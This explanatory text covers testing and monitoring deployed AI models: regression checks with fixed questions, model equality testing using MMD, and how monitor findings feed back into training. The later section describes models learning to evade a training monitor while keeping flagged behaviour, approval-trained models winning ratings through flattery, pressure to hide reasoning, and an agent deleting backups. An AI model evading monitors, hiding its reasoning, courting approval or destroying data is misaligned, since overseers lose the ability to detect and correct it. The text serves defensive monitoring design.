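Providers eventually retire fixed versions. If a provider gives 60 days' notice and the customer needs 45 days to test and adapt its product, the customer has 15 days to spare. A customer that waits until the last moment may also have to adapt to changes from several versions at once. Until it updates, it may lack corrections that the provider has made only in newer versions.

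Even if a customer fixes the model to one version, the provider may still change its serving software or classifiers, so the customer needs its own tests. For example, it can save 500 questions with known answers and ask the model the same questions every week.

Suppose the model gets 450 of 500 questions right one week and 435 the next. If the questions were different each week, this drop of three percentage points could easily be chance. Because they are the same, the customer can count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 25 changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. An unchanged model's answers also vary from run to run, but they should switch in both directions about equally often. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

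That would be fairly strong evidence from a single test, but a customer who tests every week needs a stricter threshold or a second run to limit false alarms.

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but a customer can still test whether the outputs have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared samples of text from an API with samples from a reference copy of the model. Their most useful tests measured the maximum mean discrepancy. With $s$ as a measure of how similar two texts are, its square is

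$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{s}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{s}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{old, new}}$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between texts from the two groups named. If the model has not changed, an old text should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. With average similarities of 0.62 within the old group, 0.60 within the new group and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.12. To find out whether chance could produce this, the customer can shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled result is as large.

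With an average of ten samples per prompt, a test of this kind had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations, such as compressing the model to save money. The same test was then applied to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it detected that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

The researchers could run Llama themselves because its weights are public. A customer of a closed model has to use its own saved outputs as the reference, so it can detect only changes made after it began saving them. A detected difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the new outputs may be just as good or better, so the customer still has to read some of them.

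### From monitoring back to training

The management function sends feedback to training that corrects the beam model's errors. The correct answer comes from a full sweep that the model cannot influence, so the model can do better on the check only by predicting better beams.

Verdicts on behaviour are less reliable. Training on a monitor's verdicts can teach a model to pass the monitor's checks while keeping the behaviour they are meant to detect. The monitor then flags fewer problems, and the company may find the rest harder to detect.

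OpenAI trained its GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests used the same kind of data to judge the result. A model that had learned to win users' approval was therefore likely to do well in the tests, whether or not its answers had improved.

The same risk applies to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI's practice was to withhold this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. The graders can still reward or penalise the answer, but they don't directly reward reasoning that looks harmless. This reduces the pressure on the model to hide something, but some pressure remains because training on answers can also affect the reasoning that leads to them.

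If companies never trained on what monitors find, a company that knew its agent deleted backups would have to leave the fault in place or rely on blocking the action each time. Real incidents also contain circumstances that nobody thought to include in a test. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in July 2026 supports using these incidents, because the model behaved more safely in use as it improved on tests built from them.

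A company can learn from incidents without training directly on the monitor's verdicts. If investigators find that an agent deleted the backups because it had forgotten an instruction from several hours earlier, engineers can train it to remember instructions in many kinds of long task. They can reserve some types of incident for testing, as developers of the beam model can reserve whole streets.

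A held-out monitor, not used in training, provides another check. Suppose the training monitor flags 100 of 100,000 tasks before an update and 10 afterwards. If the held-out monitor's count falls only from 100 to 80, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor more than to behave well. If both counts fall to 10, a real improvement is more likely, although two monitors built from similar models may miss the same things.

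The held-out monitor also loses some independence each time the company uses it to choose between versions, just as test sweeps do when developers use them to choose a beam model. The company can use one monitor to choose candidates and a second only for the final decision, then replace the second when it has influenced too many releases.
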